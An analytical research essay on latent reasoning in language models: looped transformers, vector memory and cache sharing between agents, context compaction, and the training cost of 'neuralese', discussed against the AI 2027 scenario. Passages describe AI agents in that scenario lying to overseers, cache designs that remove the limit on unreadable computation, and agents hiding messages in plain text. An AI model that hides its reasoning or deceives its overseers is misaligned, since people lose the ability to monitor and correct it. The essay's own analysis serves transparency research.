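Predicting text well takes a lot of factual knowledge, and loops don't seem to help models store it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. Loops do seem to help with reasoning. Another of their tasks was to work out nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, without writing intermediate results. The table gives accuracy on expressions with 24 operations.

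| Layers | Loops | Layer steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11.0% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 35.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 78.0% |

A model that ran three layers four times did far better than one with 12 different layers, with the same computation and a quarter of the parameters. The 12-layer model scored 94.4% when training and testing stopped at 16 operations, so it could learn this kind of task. It may have needed more training at 24 operations.

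Looping has shown smaller benefits with ordinary text. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), deepening a model by looping it improved accuracy on simple reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as adding new layers did. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, though their models may have been too small to show one. So at equal compute, looping seems to leave a model with less knowledge but similar or somewhat better reasoning.

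### Adding loops to an existing model

Loops would be more attractive if a company could add them to an existing model. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) was one attempt to do so. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) split a small, half-billion-parameter Qwen model into entry layers, a looped block and exit layers. The new parts leave the first loop essentially unchanged, and with one loop the model did no worse than the original on a set of science questions.

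The model then learned to carry out one step of a task on each loop. It had to be trained on the correct intermediate steps, but it kept the skill when later training graded only its final answers. Training 6 million new parameters gave an overall accuracy of 83.8%, almost the same as the 84.0% from retraining 180 million. The model also reached 70% accuracy at up to 18 steps, about one and a half times the depth used in training. However, it kept taking steps after a problem was finished, so it still needed something else to determine when to stop.

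General language models have gained less from extra loops. Prairie and colleagues ran theirs for up to twice the usual number of loops and found that improvement levelled off near the number used in training. Ouro got slightly worse after its fourth loop, and the 1.4B model's MMLU score fell from 67.5% to 64.5% by the eighth.

### LoopCoder-v2

In the largest controlled experiment on loop counts, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*LoopCoder-v2*, June 2026) trained four programming models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens. Each model had 7 billion parameters and 14 layers. One ran its layers once, and the others ran theirs two, three and four times. The models were otherwise trained in the same way.

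In an ordinary looped model, loop 2 can't start until loop 1 finishes, so two loops take twice as long. LoopCoder-v2 avoids most of this delay by starting loop 2 from the current token's embedding plus the previous token's loop 1 result. Loop 2 no longer needs the current token's loop 1 result, so a chip can run the loops side by side in about the time of one pass. Later loops also read the vectors that loop 1 cached and a window of 64 recent tokens from their own loop, which keeps memory use nearly constant. Two loops still require twice the arithmetic, so, as with LOTUS, the time saved depends on the chip having spare capacity.

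| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 81.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 11.2 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 35.3 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 41.4 |
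| Average of ten tests | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

Running the layers twice raised the average score by 8.5 points, but running them three times left it slightly below that of the model without loops.

Yang and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff. Each loop refines the model's vectors, but the offset gives each token information meant for its neighbour. In the four-loop model, loop 2 changed the predictions most and left the vectors most varied. Later loops contributed less, while the mismatch from the offset stayed about the same size, so the harm outweighed the benefit beyond two loops.

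This is a reasonable account, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Yang and colleagues report that the penalty from the offset is 30 to 45 times the gain from each extra loop. They measure the penalty as a distance between vectors and the gain as a change in probabilities, so the ratio doesn't show which matters more. They also treat reversals of direction from one loop to the next as a sign of unproductive work, but the sharpest reversal came at loop 2, which they consider the most useful loop.

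The best number of loops probably depends on the design. Ouro has no offset, and its base models generally improved up to four loops. Prairie and colleagues' best small model used ten. The LoopCoder-v2 experiment has only one model for each loop count, so chance differences in training may have contributed even to the drop from 64.4 to 27.6. It also compares models with equal parameter counts but different amounts of compute. An ordinary model with twice as many layers would have taken about as much compute to train as the two-loop model and might have done just as well.

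### Loops together with written reasoning

Yang and colleagues then trained a version of the two-loop model to write out its reasoning. It improved on all five tests they report, by 26.9 points on LiveCodeBench and by 2.7 to 6.6 points on the other four. They conclude that combining loops with written reasoning helps more than the sum of their separate gains. Their explanation is that writing divides a problem into steps, and looping improves the model's work within each step.

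Testing this claim requires four scores, and the paper gives three of them for LiveCodeBench.

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One loop | 27.4 | Not reported |
| Two loops | 35.4 | 62.3 |

Looping alone adds 8 points, so the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains only if the missing score, for the one-loop model with written reasoning, is below 62.3 − 8.0 = 54.3. Yang and colleagues say that written reasoning does not improve the one-loop model on these tasks, which would put the score at 27.4 or lower. That would be surprising, because written reasoning usually helps ordinary models a lot on hard problems, and it more than doubled even GPT-2's score on GSM8K. Without the missing score, the claim that the two gains multiply each other is unproven.

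To be useful in a transparent model, loops need only help a model that also writes out its reasoning. Ouro's "Thinking" versions combine loops with written reasoning, and were trained on 8.3 million examples weighted towards mathematics and programming. On AIME 2025, the 2.6B version scored 2.0% with one loop, 40.7% with two and about 50% with three or four. These scores exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model that has learned to use four loops works poorly with one. But they show that looping and written reasoning can work together in a single model.

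The comparison with ordinary reasoning models is less favourable to looping.

| Test | Ouro 2.6B Thinking | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.7 | 54.5 | 59.1 |

Before learning to write out its reasoning, Ouro 2.6B was roughly level with Qwen3 8B. When the models reason in writing, Ouro is closer to Qwen3 4B on three of these four tests, although it does more computation per token than either Qwen3 model. If loops made written reasoning much more effective, we would expect Ouro to improve relative to Qwen3. Its relative decline may instead be due to differences in later training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro without significant gains, partly because standard software for generating text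 quickly can't handle a model that varies its number of loops.

In these experiments, the ordinary model did not get the extra computation that the looped model used. With the same computation, a model that runs its layers once can write about twice as many tokens as one that runs them twice. Longer written reasoning might help as much as looping, and people could read it.

### What a transparent model could keep

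In AI 2027, Safer-1 gives up all the recurrence in Agent-4's neuralese, but it could keep some and still have a chain of thought that its developers can read. A model that runs its layers four times before writing each token can send an intermediate result back to its early layers three times, and it still passes its results from one forward pass to the next as text. Compared with Agent-4, it would lose only the ability to keep sending results back indefinitely without writing anything down.

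The capability penalty is therefore the gap between neuralese and the best model that combines written reasoning with a limited number of loops. If loops help as much as LoopCoder-v2 suggests, a readable model can use them too. If they help little at equal compute, as Schwethelm and colleagues' results suggest for general text prediction, a model loses little by giving them up. Either way, the penalty depends on how much unlimited recurrence adds beyond the first few loops. The plateaus in Ouro and Parcae are only indirect evidence that it adds little, because those models repeatedly process the same token, whereas neuralese would carry a long line of reasoning through many different thoughts.

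### The longer stretch between words

Each loop increases the amount of reasoning a model can do before anyone sees a word of it. Four loops quadruple the model's opaque serial depth, the length of the reasoning that no one can read. This is a real loss of transparency, but a small one compared with continuous thoughts, which can increase that depth by a factor of thousands.

Looped models don't have to be deep, even counting every repeat of a layer. LoopCoder-v2 has 14 layers and its best version runs them twice, so each token goes through 28, about a third as many as in an ordinary 80-layer model. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models have the same depth as their ordinary ones. A company could decide how many layers of unreadable computation it would accept per token, then use either repeated layers or different ones within that limit.

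Looping can also make a model better at hidden reasoning without lengthening the unreadable computation before each word. In the nested arithmetic task, all four 12-step models had the same depth, but the one with three layers and four loops solved 92% of the hardest problems without writing anything, compared with 35% for the one without loops. Developers would therefore need to test directly how hard a problem a looped model can solve before it writes, as researchers already do with ordinary models by making them answer immediately.

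Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every loop, so people can see which word it would have chosen at each stage. As with DiffusionGemma's revisions, this can show them where the answer changed, but not why.

The limit on hidden reasoning also depends on how a company stores the model's cached vectors. Ouro normally keeps a separate cache for each of its four loops, which takes four times the memory of a single cache. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that it could generate text using only the last loop's cache. Accuracy fell from 78.92% to 78.85% on GSM8K and by two points on MATH-500. But with this change, the first loop at each new token reads what the fourth loop stored at earlier tokens. Later loops can then feed into earlier ones, which removes the limit on hidden computation. Ouro did not learn to reason this way, but a model trained with such a cache might.

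LoopCoder-v2 saves memory without creating this path, because its later loops read from the first loop's cache and the first loop never reads from theirs. Ouro can't simply switch to that arrangement, because its GSM8K score fell to 18.7% when it kept only the first loop's cache. A company that wants both the memory savings and a firm limit on hidden reasoning would have to choose a suitable cache design before training.

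## Latent memory across tasks and between agents

In AI 2027, neuralese recurrence extends a single line of thought, while neuralese memory stores results for later. A system can have either without the other. Coconut feeds continuous thoughts back into itself while solving one problem and keeps nothing afterwards. A model that reasons entirely in English could save vectors at the end of one task and load them at the start of the next.

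### The shared bank and the lock

Each of Agent-3's shared memory banks serves all the agents that work for one person or company, or in one type of job, such as programming. OpenBrain can detach each copy's memory module, and AI 2027 describes a safety test that relies on this. A supervisor has Agent-3 carry out an experiment, wipes its memory, presents the same experiment in a different way and reports any difference in the results.

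When OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory bank in the slowdown ending, half a million copies lose their "telepathic" communication and have to write to each other in Slack. They can no longer coordinate easily, and many have to invent new lies to maintain old ones. Weaker models are fast enough to read all of Slack, so the alignment team uses them to find the lies and trains a lie detector on the results.

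The lock removes the copies' shared memory but still lets each copy think in neuralese. That would make it a good test of the value of shared memory, but AI 2027 gives no progress multiplier for Agent-4 after the lock. Safer-1 then has neither shared memory nor recurrence.

### Where a system can keep its vectors

One approach adds memory tokens. The model reads a long text in segments, each with a few extra positions, and learns during training to store information there that is useful for later segments. The vectors at these positions then become part of the next segment's input.

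Another approach is to save the attention cache, the vectors that each layer stores for earlier tokens. Full caches are large, so developers often keep only the positions that matter most. *KVMARK* (2026) keeps 10–20% of positions when one agent passes its cache to another, and *LatCom* (2026) also compresses what agents send each other. *ActiveMem* (2026) arranges an agent's latent memories in a tree, because the parts of a long task depend on each other and a flat list can mix up one part's plan with another's details.

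A system can also store memories in a network's parameters. These normally stay fixed after training, but *Titans* (2025) adds a small memory network that keeps learning while the model is in use. It learns most from unexpected text. The main model applies attention only to a limited window of recent text and relies on the memory network for anything older. *Titans Revisited* (2025) focuses on a version in which the model retrieves vectors from memory for each new chunk of text and places them beside the chunk before applying attention.

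### A 2,000-token note and its cache

Suppose an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba with 36 layers, writes itself a 2,000-token note. At each layer, the model caches two vectors of 1,024 numbers for every token. Each number takes two bytes.

| What the agent stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The note as text | 2,000 tokens × about 4 bytes | 8 kilobytes |
| One residual-stream vector | 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes | 8 kilobytes |
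| The note's attention cache | 2,000 tokens × 36 layers × 2 × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes | 295 megabytes |

The cache is about 37,000 times larger than the text. If half a million agents each stored one such note, the text would take 4 gigabytes and the caches would take 147 terabytes. Keeping only 10% of the positions would still leave each cache thousands of times larger than its note.

A single vector from this model takes up as much space as 2,000 tokens of English. Vector memory would therefore be more compressed than text, as AI 2027 describes it, only if a few vectors could replace a very long note.

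Most of the cache's extra size just saves time, because anyone with the note and the model can recompute the cache by having the model read the note. A cache holds more information than its text only if the model computed it with access to something that is no longer available.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra information is useful. A model answered 58.42% of questions correctly when it read only the question, and 63.39% when it read some worked examples first. When they let it read both but deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered, it scored 62.34%. The question's vectors had retained nearly 80% of the benefit of the examples without taking up any more space. This is good evidence that vectors can carry useful context that the corresponding words don't express, though a written note about the examples might have helped too.

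### Passing a cache to a different model

In Fu and colleagues' own method, one model sends its cache to another. Both models read the same question. A small trained network, the fuser, converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds it to the receiver's cache. A learned gate for each layer can block the addition. The receiver then writes the answer. In the text version, the sender writes an analysis of the question, which the receiver reads before answering.

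The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and the tests were multiple-choice. With three different senders, the cache method scored an average of 5.36, 4.15 and 3.06 points higher than text. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, it was also faster, taking 445 milliseconds per answer on a general knowledge test, compared with 1,596 for text. Nearly all the difference came from writing the message. The sender needed 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens, while the receiver read 332 tokens in 32 milliseconds.

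The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the fuser had been trained on 500,000 examples and the text version had no training. To help separate the effects, Fu and colleagues also tested the receiver trained by itself and, separately, a setup with a second copy of the receiver as the sender. The table averages their scores on the four tests, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the other model.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
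|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after training | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a text message from the other model | 42.6% |
| Receiver with a cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver with a cache from the other model | 48.0% |

A cache from a copy of the receiving model beats the text message by nearly 4 points, although the copy has no information that the receiver lacks. Using the other model's cache instead adds only about 1.5 points. So most of the advantage over text seems to come from the trained fuser and the extra computation. A fair comparison of caches and text would also train the models to write and read useful messages.

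### A team of agents without messages

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further with LatentMAS, a system in which agents both think and communicate in vectors. One version has four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. All four run on the same model, which needs no extra training:

1. The planner reads the question and produces up to 80 continuous thoughts. A fixed matrix converts each final-layer vector into something closer to a token embedding before it goes back in.
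2. The planner's cache, covering both the question and its thoughts, goes to the critic, which places it in front of its own cache at every layer.
3. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn.
4. The solver reads the accumulated cache and writes the answer in text.

Across nine tests and several model sizes, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same team communicating in text. It was four times faster and produced 70.8% fewer tokens. In a second arrangement, where specialists work separately and a summariser combines their results, the gain was 4.6%. The paper's headline figure of 14.6% is for LatentMAS against a single model. These are results for the four-agent team on Qwen3-8B:

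| Test | One model | Text team | LatentMAS | Time, text team | Time, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 1,739 s | 543 s |
| MedQA (medicine) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 1,923 s | 928 s |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,628 s | 1,275 s |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 5,771 s | 854 s |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 2,808 s | 688 s |
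| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 3,150 s | 820 s |

The speedup is large and consistent, but the gains in accuracy are mostly small. On AIME 2024, the 3.4-point gain is one problem out of 30. The text results also look low. In the comparison with Ouro, Qwen3 8B working alone and reasoning in writing scored 73.0% and 66.7% on the two AIME tests, well above LatentMAS with four agents. Zou, Qiu and colleagues cut off each agent's output at 20,000 tokens on these tests, which may explain part of the difference.

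LatentMAS also does much of its reasoning in text. On AIME 2024, the system wrote about 9,000 tokens per problem, while the first three agents together used at most 240 continuous thoughts. In tests with the 14B model, accuracy peaked at 40 to 80 thoughts per agent and then levelled off or fell. LatentMAS's results support replacing long messages between agents with something shorter, but they provide little evidence about replacing the solver's written reasoning.

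It is also unclear how much the shared cache contributes, because LatentMAS changes how agents think as well as how they communicate. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a comparison that keeps the reasoning method the same and changes only the contents of the cache the receiver gets. If a cache from the wrong question helped as much as one from the right question, the benefit would not come from communication between the agents.

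### How agents remember in 2026

Agents that work for hours fill their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Most popular coding agents deal with this by compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), when the history passes a set length, OpenAI's Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise, then continues from the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found similar triggers in Aider, OpenHands and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI also prompts the model afterwards to check whether the summary has left out anything critical.

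Only 9.7% of the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed had any compactions, and those sessions averaged 3.7. The share was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude, which has a longer context. But a few sessions had more than 30 compactions, and a research project lasting weeks would presumably be closer to those.

Other systems keep the full record outside the context window. *Memex(RL)* (2026) gives the agent short working notes with an index to complete records stored elsewhere. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) use a simpler plain-text log of everything that has happened, with a tool for searching it by pattern. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to use this log and compared it with other ways of managing context on five tasks, including research sessions with many questions. No alternative was both more efficient and more accurate on any of the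 tasks.

Text memory is also easy to move, because a new model can read its predecessor's notes even if the two come from different companies. Agents can pass caches directly to each other only if they share an architecture, as *KVMARK* points out. Otherwise someone has to train a converter, such as Fu and colleagues' fuser. Fu and colleagues say connecting large numbers of models this way is still an open problem. Sending whole caches also takes a lot of resources, and *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, ranks it as the most resource-intensive of the methods it covers. OpenBrain replaces its best model every few months, so it would have to convert its vector memories each time or lose them.

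People can correct a text note by deleting the wrong line, and they can search half a million agents' notes for a word, but they can't do either directly with a cache. LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns an agent's thoughts into text, but a supervisor then has to trust the translation. Tampering is also hard to detect, so *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that breaks if someone alters a cache on its way between agents. People can inspect text, though they could still miss messages that agents hide in ordinary English.

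### What a summary loses

A summary is shorter than the history it replaces, so different histories can produce the same summary. *KVMem* (2026) uses this to show that no summary can be safe for every future question. Suppose an agent tries a learning rate of 0.001 in one history and 0.003 in another, and the summary in both cases reads "the first training run was unstable". If the agent later needs to know which rate to avoid, it can't find out from the summary. A longer summary reduces the risk but takes up space that compaction was meant to free.

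Agents may also fail to notice what a summary has left out. *CliffCompaction* (2026) observes that when a summary gets most things right, the model proceeds as if the summary were complete and doesn't go back to the original files. Small errors then build up. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), cites a finding that generic summaries drop details that later steps need. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

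The most relevant measurement shows a smaller problem than these arguments imply. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three benchmarks made up of long tasks. Two of the benchmarks resemble AI research. In PaperBench an agent reproduces the results of research papers, and in PostTrainBench it improves a language model through further training. No method consistently beat the default, in which the model summarises its own history. Even saving the entire history to a file before each compaction brought no consistent gain.

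If a complete record doesn't help, either the summaries kept what mattered or the agents didn't look up what was missing. It's plausible that the summaries were enough, because an agent's code and results stay on disk whatever happens to its context. If the agents instead failed to look things up, latent memory could help more, since it could bring back a forgotten detail without the agent having to realise it needed one. But a vector memory small enough to be practical would also have to discard information, and it would be just as hard to predict what will matter later.

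None of these experiments measures how much worse an agent does on long research tasks when it has to use text instead of latent memory. LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache mostly tested models on short, self-contained questions, and the compaction study compared ways of shortening an agent's history. A direct test would give the same model a vector memory for one research project and written notes for another of equal difficulty, with the same amount of compute and enough training to use each well.

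## Why latent reasoning is costly to train, and whether frontier models use it

The best models of 2025 still thought in text, even though vectors can carry much more information than words. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cost of training models to reason in vectors. That cost differs between pretraining and reinforcement learning because it depends on which parts of the work a computer can do at the same time.

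### Why a four-word sentence takes four passes

AI 2027 uses the sentence "This is an example". In pretraining, the computer has the whole text from the start.

| Position | Word the model reads | What neuralese adds to the input | Word to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This | Nothing yet | is |
| 2 | is | Final vector from position 1 | an |
| 3 | an | Final vector from position 2 | example |
| 4 | example | Final vector from position 3 | Whatever comes next |

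During training, an ordinary transformer processes all four positions in a single pass because each position's input comes from the text, not from the model's guesses. If the model guesses "was" after "This", training corrects the guess, but position 2 still receives "is", the next word in the text.

With neuralese, position 2 also needs a vector that doesn't exist until position 1 has gone through every layer, so the model needs four passes, one after another. The corrections then have to travel through those passes in reverse order.

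The two designs do about the same amount of arithmetic, but chips are efficient only when they do a lot of it at once. A company could keep its chips busy by training on thousands of texts in parallel, taking the first word of each, then the second, and so on. This helps up to a point, but a model that takes longer to process each text can make fewer updates before the training run ends. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Rauno Arike explains that training runs rarely last more than six months, because companies want to use the latest hardware and methods.

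Suppose a forward and backward pass through the model takes at least 50 milliseconds for one position. A neuralese model, which must process positions one after another, then takes 200 seconds on a text of 4,000 tokens, while an ordinary transformer with enough chips could process the whole text in 50 milliseconds. In six months the neuralese model could make about 79,000 updates, so it would need about 190 million tokens in each update to get through 15 trillion tokens. Above a certain size, larger updates bring sharply diminishing returns, so the company would probably have to train on less text.

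Arike notes that the problem arises only when a model transforms the previous position's vector nonlinearly. Mamba and looped models avoid it, but neuralese would send each vector through a full stack of nonlinear layers. A company can pretrain an ordinary transformer and convert it to latent reasoning afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did with Coconut, or pretrain on short latent chains and hope that the model generalizes to long ones. According to Arike, neither approach had worked at scale.

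### Learning from a model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning first has the model attempt a problem, then adjusts the model based on how well it did.

Neuralese causes no extra delay in the first phase, because a text model has to write its attempt one token at a time, just as a latent model has to produce its thoughts one at a time. This is why Arike expects latent designs to look better as companies use more of their computing power for post-training, the training after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

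In the second phase, however, a 10,000-token attempt that the model has already written is known text, just like "This is an example", so the computer can process all of it in parallel. If the attempt is instead a chain of 10,000 vectors that the network computed, the computer must calculate, one step at a time, how a small change in the first vector would have altered the second, how that would have altered the third, and so on to the answer.

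The delay is still much smaller than in pretraining. A backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The latent model therefore needs the equivalent of 10,000 steps to make its attempt and 20,000 to learn from it, while the text model needs 10,000 steps and a relatively quick parallel pass. By this rough estimate, reinforcement learning on a latent chain takes about three times as long as on a written chain of the same length.

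Long chains are also unstable to train. Over 100 steps, a correction that grows by 10% at each step becomes almost 14,000 times too large, while one that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. Arike points out that researchers have known about this problem since at least 1994, and takes the lack of a simple solution as a sign that it is hard. Developers can send corrections back through only the last few steps, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn's loops, but the model then learns little about how its early thoughts affected the answer.

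### Giving a thought a probability

Reinforcement learning also has no probabilities to raise when a network computes its latent thoughts deterministically instead of sampling them. In their work on the *SLPO* method, You et al. describe how to calculate a usable probability for latent thoughts as an open question.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) shows the consequence in a chess model that produces four latent thoughts before it names a move. Because those thoughts are deterministic, reinforcement learning in this setup changes only the words that come after them.

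To get around this, the paper adapts a 2025 recipe called SofT-GRPO. At each thought, the model scores possible tokens, keeps the top 20, adds random noise to their scores and picks the token with the highest result. It then feeds that token's ordinary embedding back in. This gives training the probability it needs, but it also turns the thought back into a token. A choice among 20 options carries at most 4.3 bits, which is less than an ordinary token can carry. The switch also immediately lowered the share of legal moves from 48% to 44%, because the model had been trained to take raw vectors as input.

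*Latent Thought Credit* keeps more of the vector. It adds the same kind of noise to the token scores but then blends the tokens' embeddings in the resulting proportions. The noise might give "seven" a weight of 80% in one attempt and 40% in the next, and training can favour whichever blend led to better answers.

*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) doesn't need to go through token scores. A normalizing flow is a reversible network that turns a complicated spread of vectors into bell curves, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The probability of a whole attempt then splits into two parts:

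log *P*(attempt) = log *P*(thoughts, given the question) + log *P*(answer, given the question and thoughts).

If the model writes a program that passes its tests, training raises both terms at once.

Making the thoughts random could also remove most of the delay in the learning phase. Once the computer has recorded the vectors that the model drew, it can treat them as known inputs, like the words of a sentence, and calculate all their probabilities in parallel. It no longer has to trace each thought's effect on the next. But every thought then contains noise, which hurt Coconut's arithmetic more than its search on logic puzzles.

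None of this has yet produced large gains. The method from You et al. barely changed how often a 1-billion-parameter model got the right answer on its first attempt. But by mid-2026 researchers had several ways to apply reinforcement learning to latent thoughts, whereas in 2024 they had few.

### When the extra cost would be worth paying

A simple model shows how much these delays matter to a company. Let *f* be the share of ordinary training compute that goes to the phases in which the model reasons in vectors, and *s* the factor by which vectors make those phases more expensive. If ordinary training costs 1, then

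total cost = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*.

According to Arike, companies until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a company that used neuralese only in post-training would have had an *f* of about 1%. xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two phases had used equal amounts of compute, which would make *f* 50%. AI 2027 gives no value for *s*, so the two slowdowns in this table are only illustrations.

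| Share of training with neuralese (*f*) | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.25 |

If neuralese multiplies the compute needed for training by 5.5, it would have to improve a model more than giving an ordinary model 5.5 times as much training compute would. No published experiment shows a gain close to that. If the multiplier is 1.25, a modest improvement would be enough.

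Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027 because developers would find better techniques and post-training would make up a larger share of training. If a company adds neuralese only after pretraining, the larger share raises the overall slowdown from a factor of 1.005 to 1.25, even with the smaller post-training slowdown of 1.5. The larger share then helps only by giving the model more time to learn to use its vectors. If a company uses neuralese throughout, with a slowdown of 10 in pretraining and 1.5 afterwards, the larger share reduces the overall slowdown from about 9.9 to 5.75, which is still prohibitive. The forecast therefore depends mostly on better techniques and on companies adding neuralese late in training.

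A latent model that thinks in fewer steps could even take less compute to train. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, Latent-SFT needed 759 steps where written reasoning took 2,766, or 3.6 times fewer. If each latent step takes three times as long to train, *s* is 3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.8, and if half of training takes this form, the total is about 0.9. This estimate treats time and compute as the same thing, and it assumes that the saving in steps would survive reinforcement learning on much longer problems. It also leaves out the compute needed to teach a text model to use vectors. Still, the forecast requires only a method that is stable over long chains and keeps most of the savings seen in small experiments, not an extraordinary discovery.

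### Arike's other arguments

Arike collects six arguments for a switch to neuralese and seven against. One of the stronger arguments in favour is that a model with neuralese can still write out its reasoning like a text model, and can also use vectors wherever they are more efficient. Xu and Sato found that text is better at some random estimates, but a model with both methods could use text for those.

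The argument is right about what a neuralese model could do, but a company has to choose between models it can train on the same budget. If neuralese makes training 25% more expensive, the text model can get 25% more training. Neuralese is then worth using only if it improves the model more than that extra training would.

Arike also suggests that training may find good reasoning methods more easily in a network's parameters than in the tokens it writes, because training adjusts the parameters directly. He adds that all the steps must fit into one forward pass. The steps of the long research problems in AI 2027 would not fit, so the argument is stronger for tasks of moderate length.

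Of the arguments against latent reasoning, the one from training data seems to me the hardest to answer. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning in words, and a model learns to reason partly by reading it, but there is no comparable collection of reasoning recorded as vectors.

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 post on AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also argues that models know how to use a chain of thought because they have read examples of people puzzling over problems and changing their minds.

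Developers can get around the shortage by using written solutions to guide the vectors, as CODI and LOTUS do. But Arike argues that thinking in vectors gains a model little if its concepts stay close to language, and that if they move far away, the model has to translate its thoughts back into the essays and code that people want from it. The experiments so far fit the first case, since LOTUS and Latent-SFT did best when their vectors stayed close to words.

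Arike also counts the long record of failed attempts as evidence against a switch. Those thirty years of failure are some evidence, but weaker than they seem, because until recently almost all training was on known text, where recurrence is at its greatest disadvantage. Methods that failed under those conditions might do better when half of training consists of a model's own attempts.

Readable reasoning is also commercially useful. Customers can see why a model misunderstood an instruction, and companies use the text in their own safeguards. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, trains models on written reasoning. A commenter on Arike's post adds that text may make models more capable. A model could insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here" into its chain of thought, continue from the edited version, and train on the result if it was better. Arike replies that neuralese models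 might also learn to examine their own thoughts, though he accepts that this could be much harder. Comparisons that train both designs the same way omit this advantage, so they may overstate what a company loses by keeping text.

Another reader argues that continual learning, in which a model updates its parameters while in use, would bring back the problem of hidden reasoning even without neuralese. Arike answers that a model would still have to write down any reasoning too long for one forward pass. That is true within one task, but not for a model that carries hidden memory between tasks.

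Arike doubts that companies would keep using readable reasoning if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable. His post leaves open whether they will be.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

The first strong sign of recurrence in a leading commercial model came on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, *The Information* compared the technique to the one in Huginn, which loops within each token and doesn't pass a vector to the next token.

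OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to give more details of the architecture later. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" on 9 September.

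If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra is far from using neuralese. Arike treats a model as using neuralese only if it can do more than 10,000 major sequential operations without passing through readable text. He counts about five such operations per layer, which gives 470 for a large Qwen3 model with 94 layers. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's depth, but Astral Codex Ten supposes 120 layers for the sake of argument. Twice that would be 240 layers, or about 1,200 operations, which is roughly an eighth of Arike's threshold.

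This estimate is speculative and depends on what Pachocki meant by depth. If Astra's loops share a cache, hidden computation could still build up from token to token, unless OpenAI's measure of depth included paths through the cache as well as the layers behind each token.

Because latent reasoning is expensive to train, one would also expect limited looping, which keeps pretraining parallel. But we can only guess whether this was OpenAI's reason.

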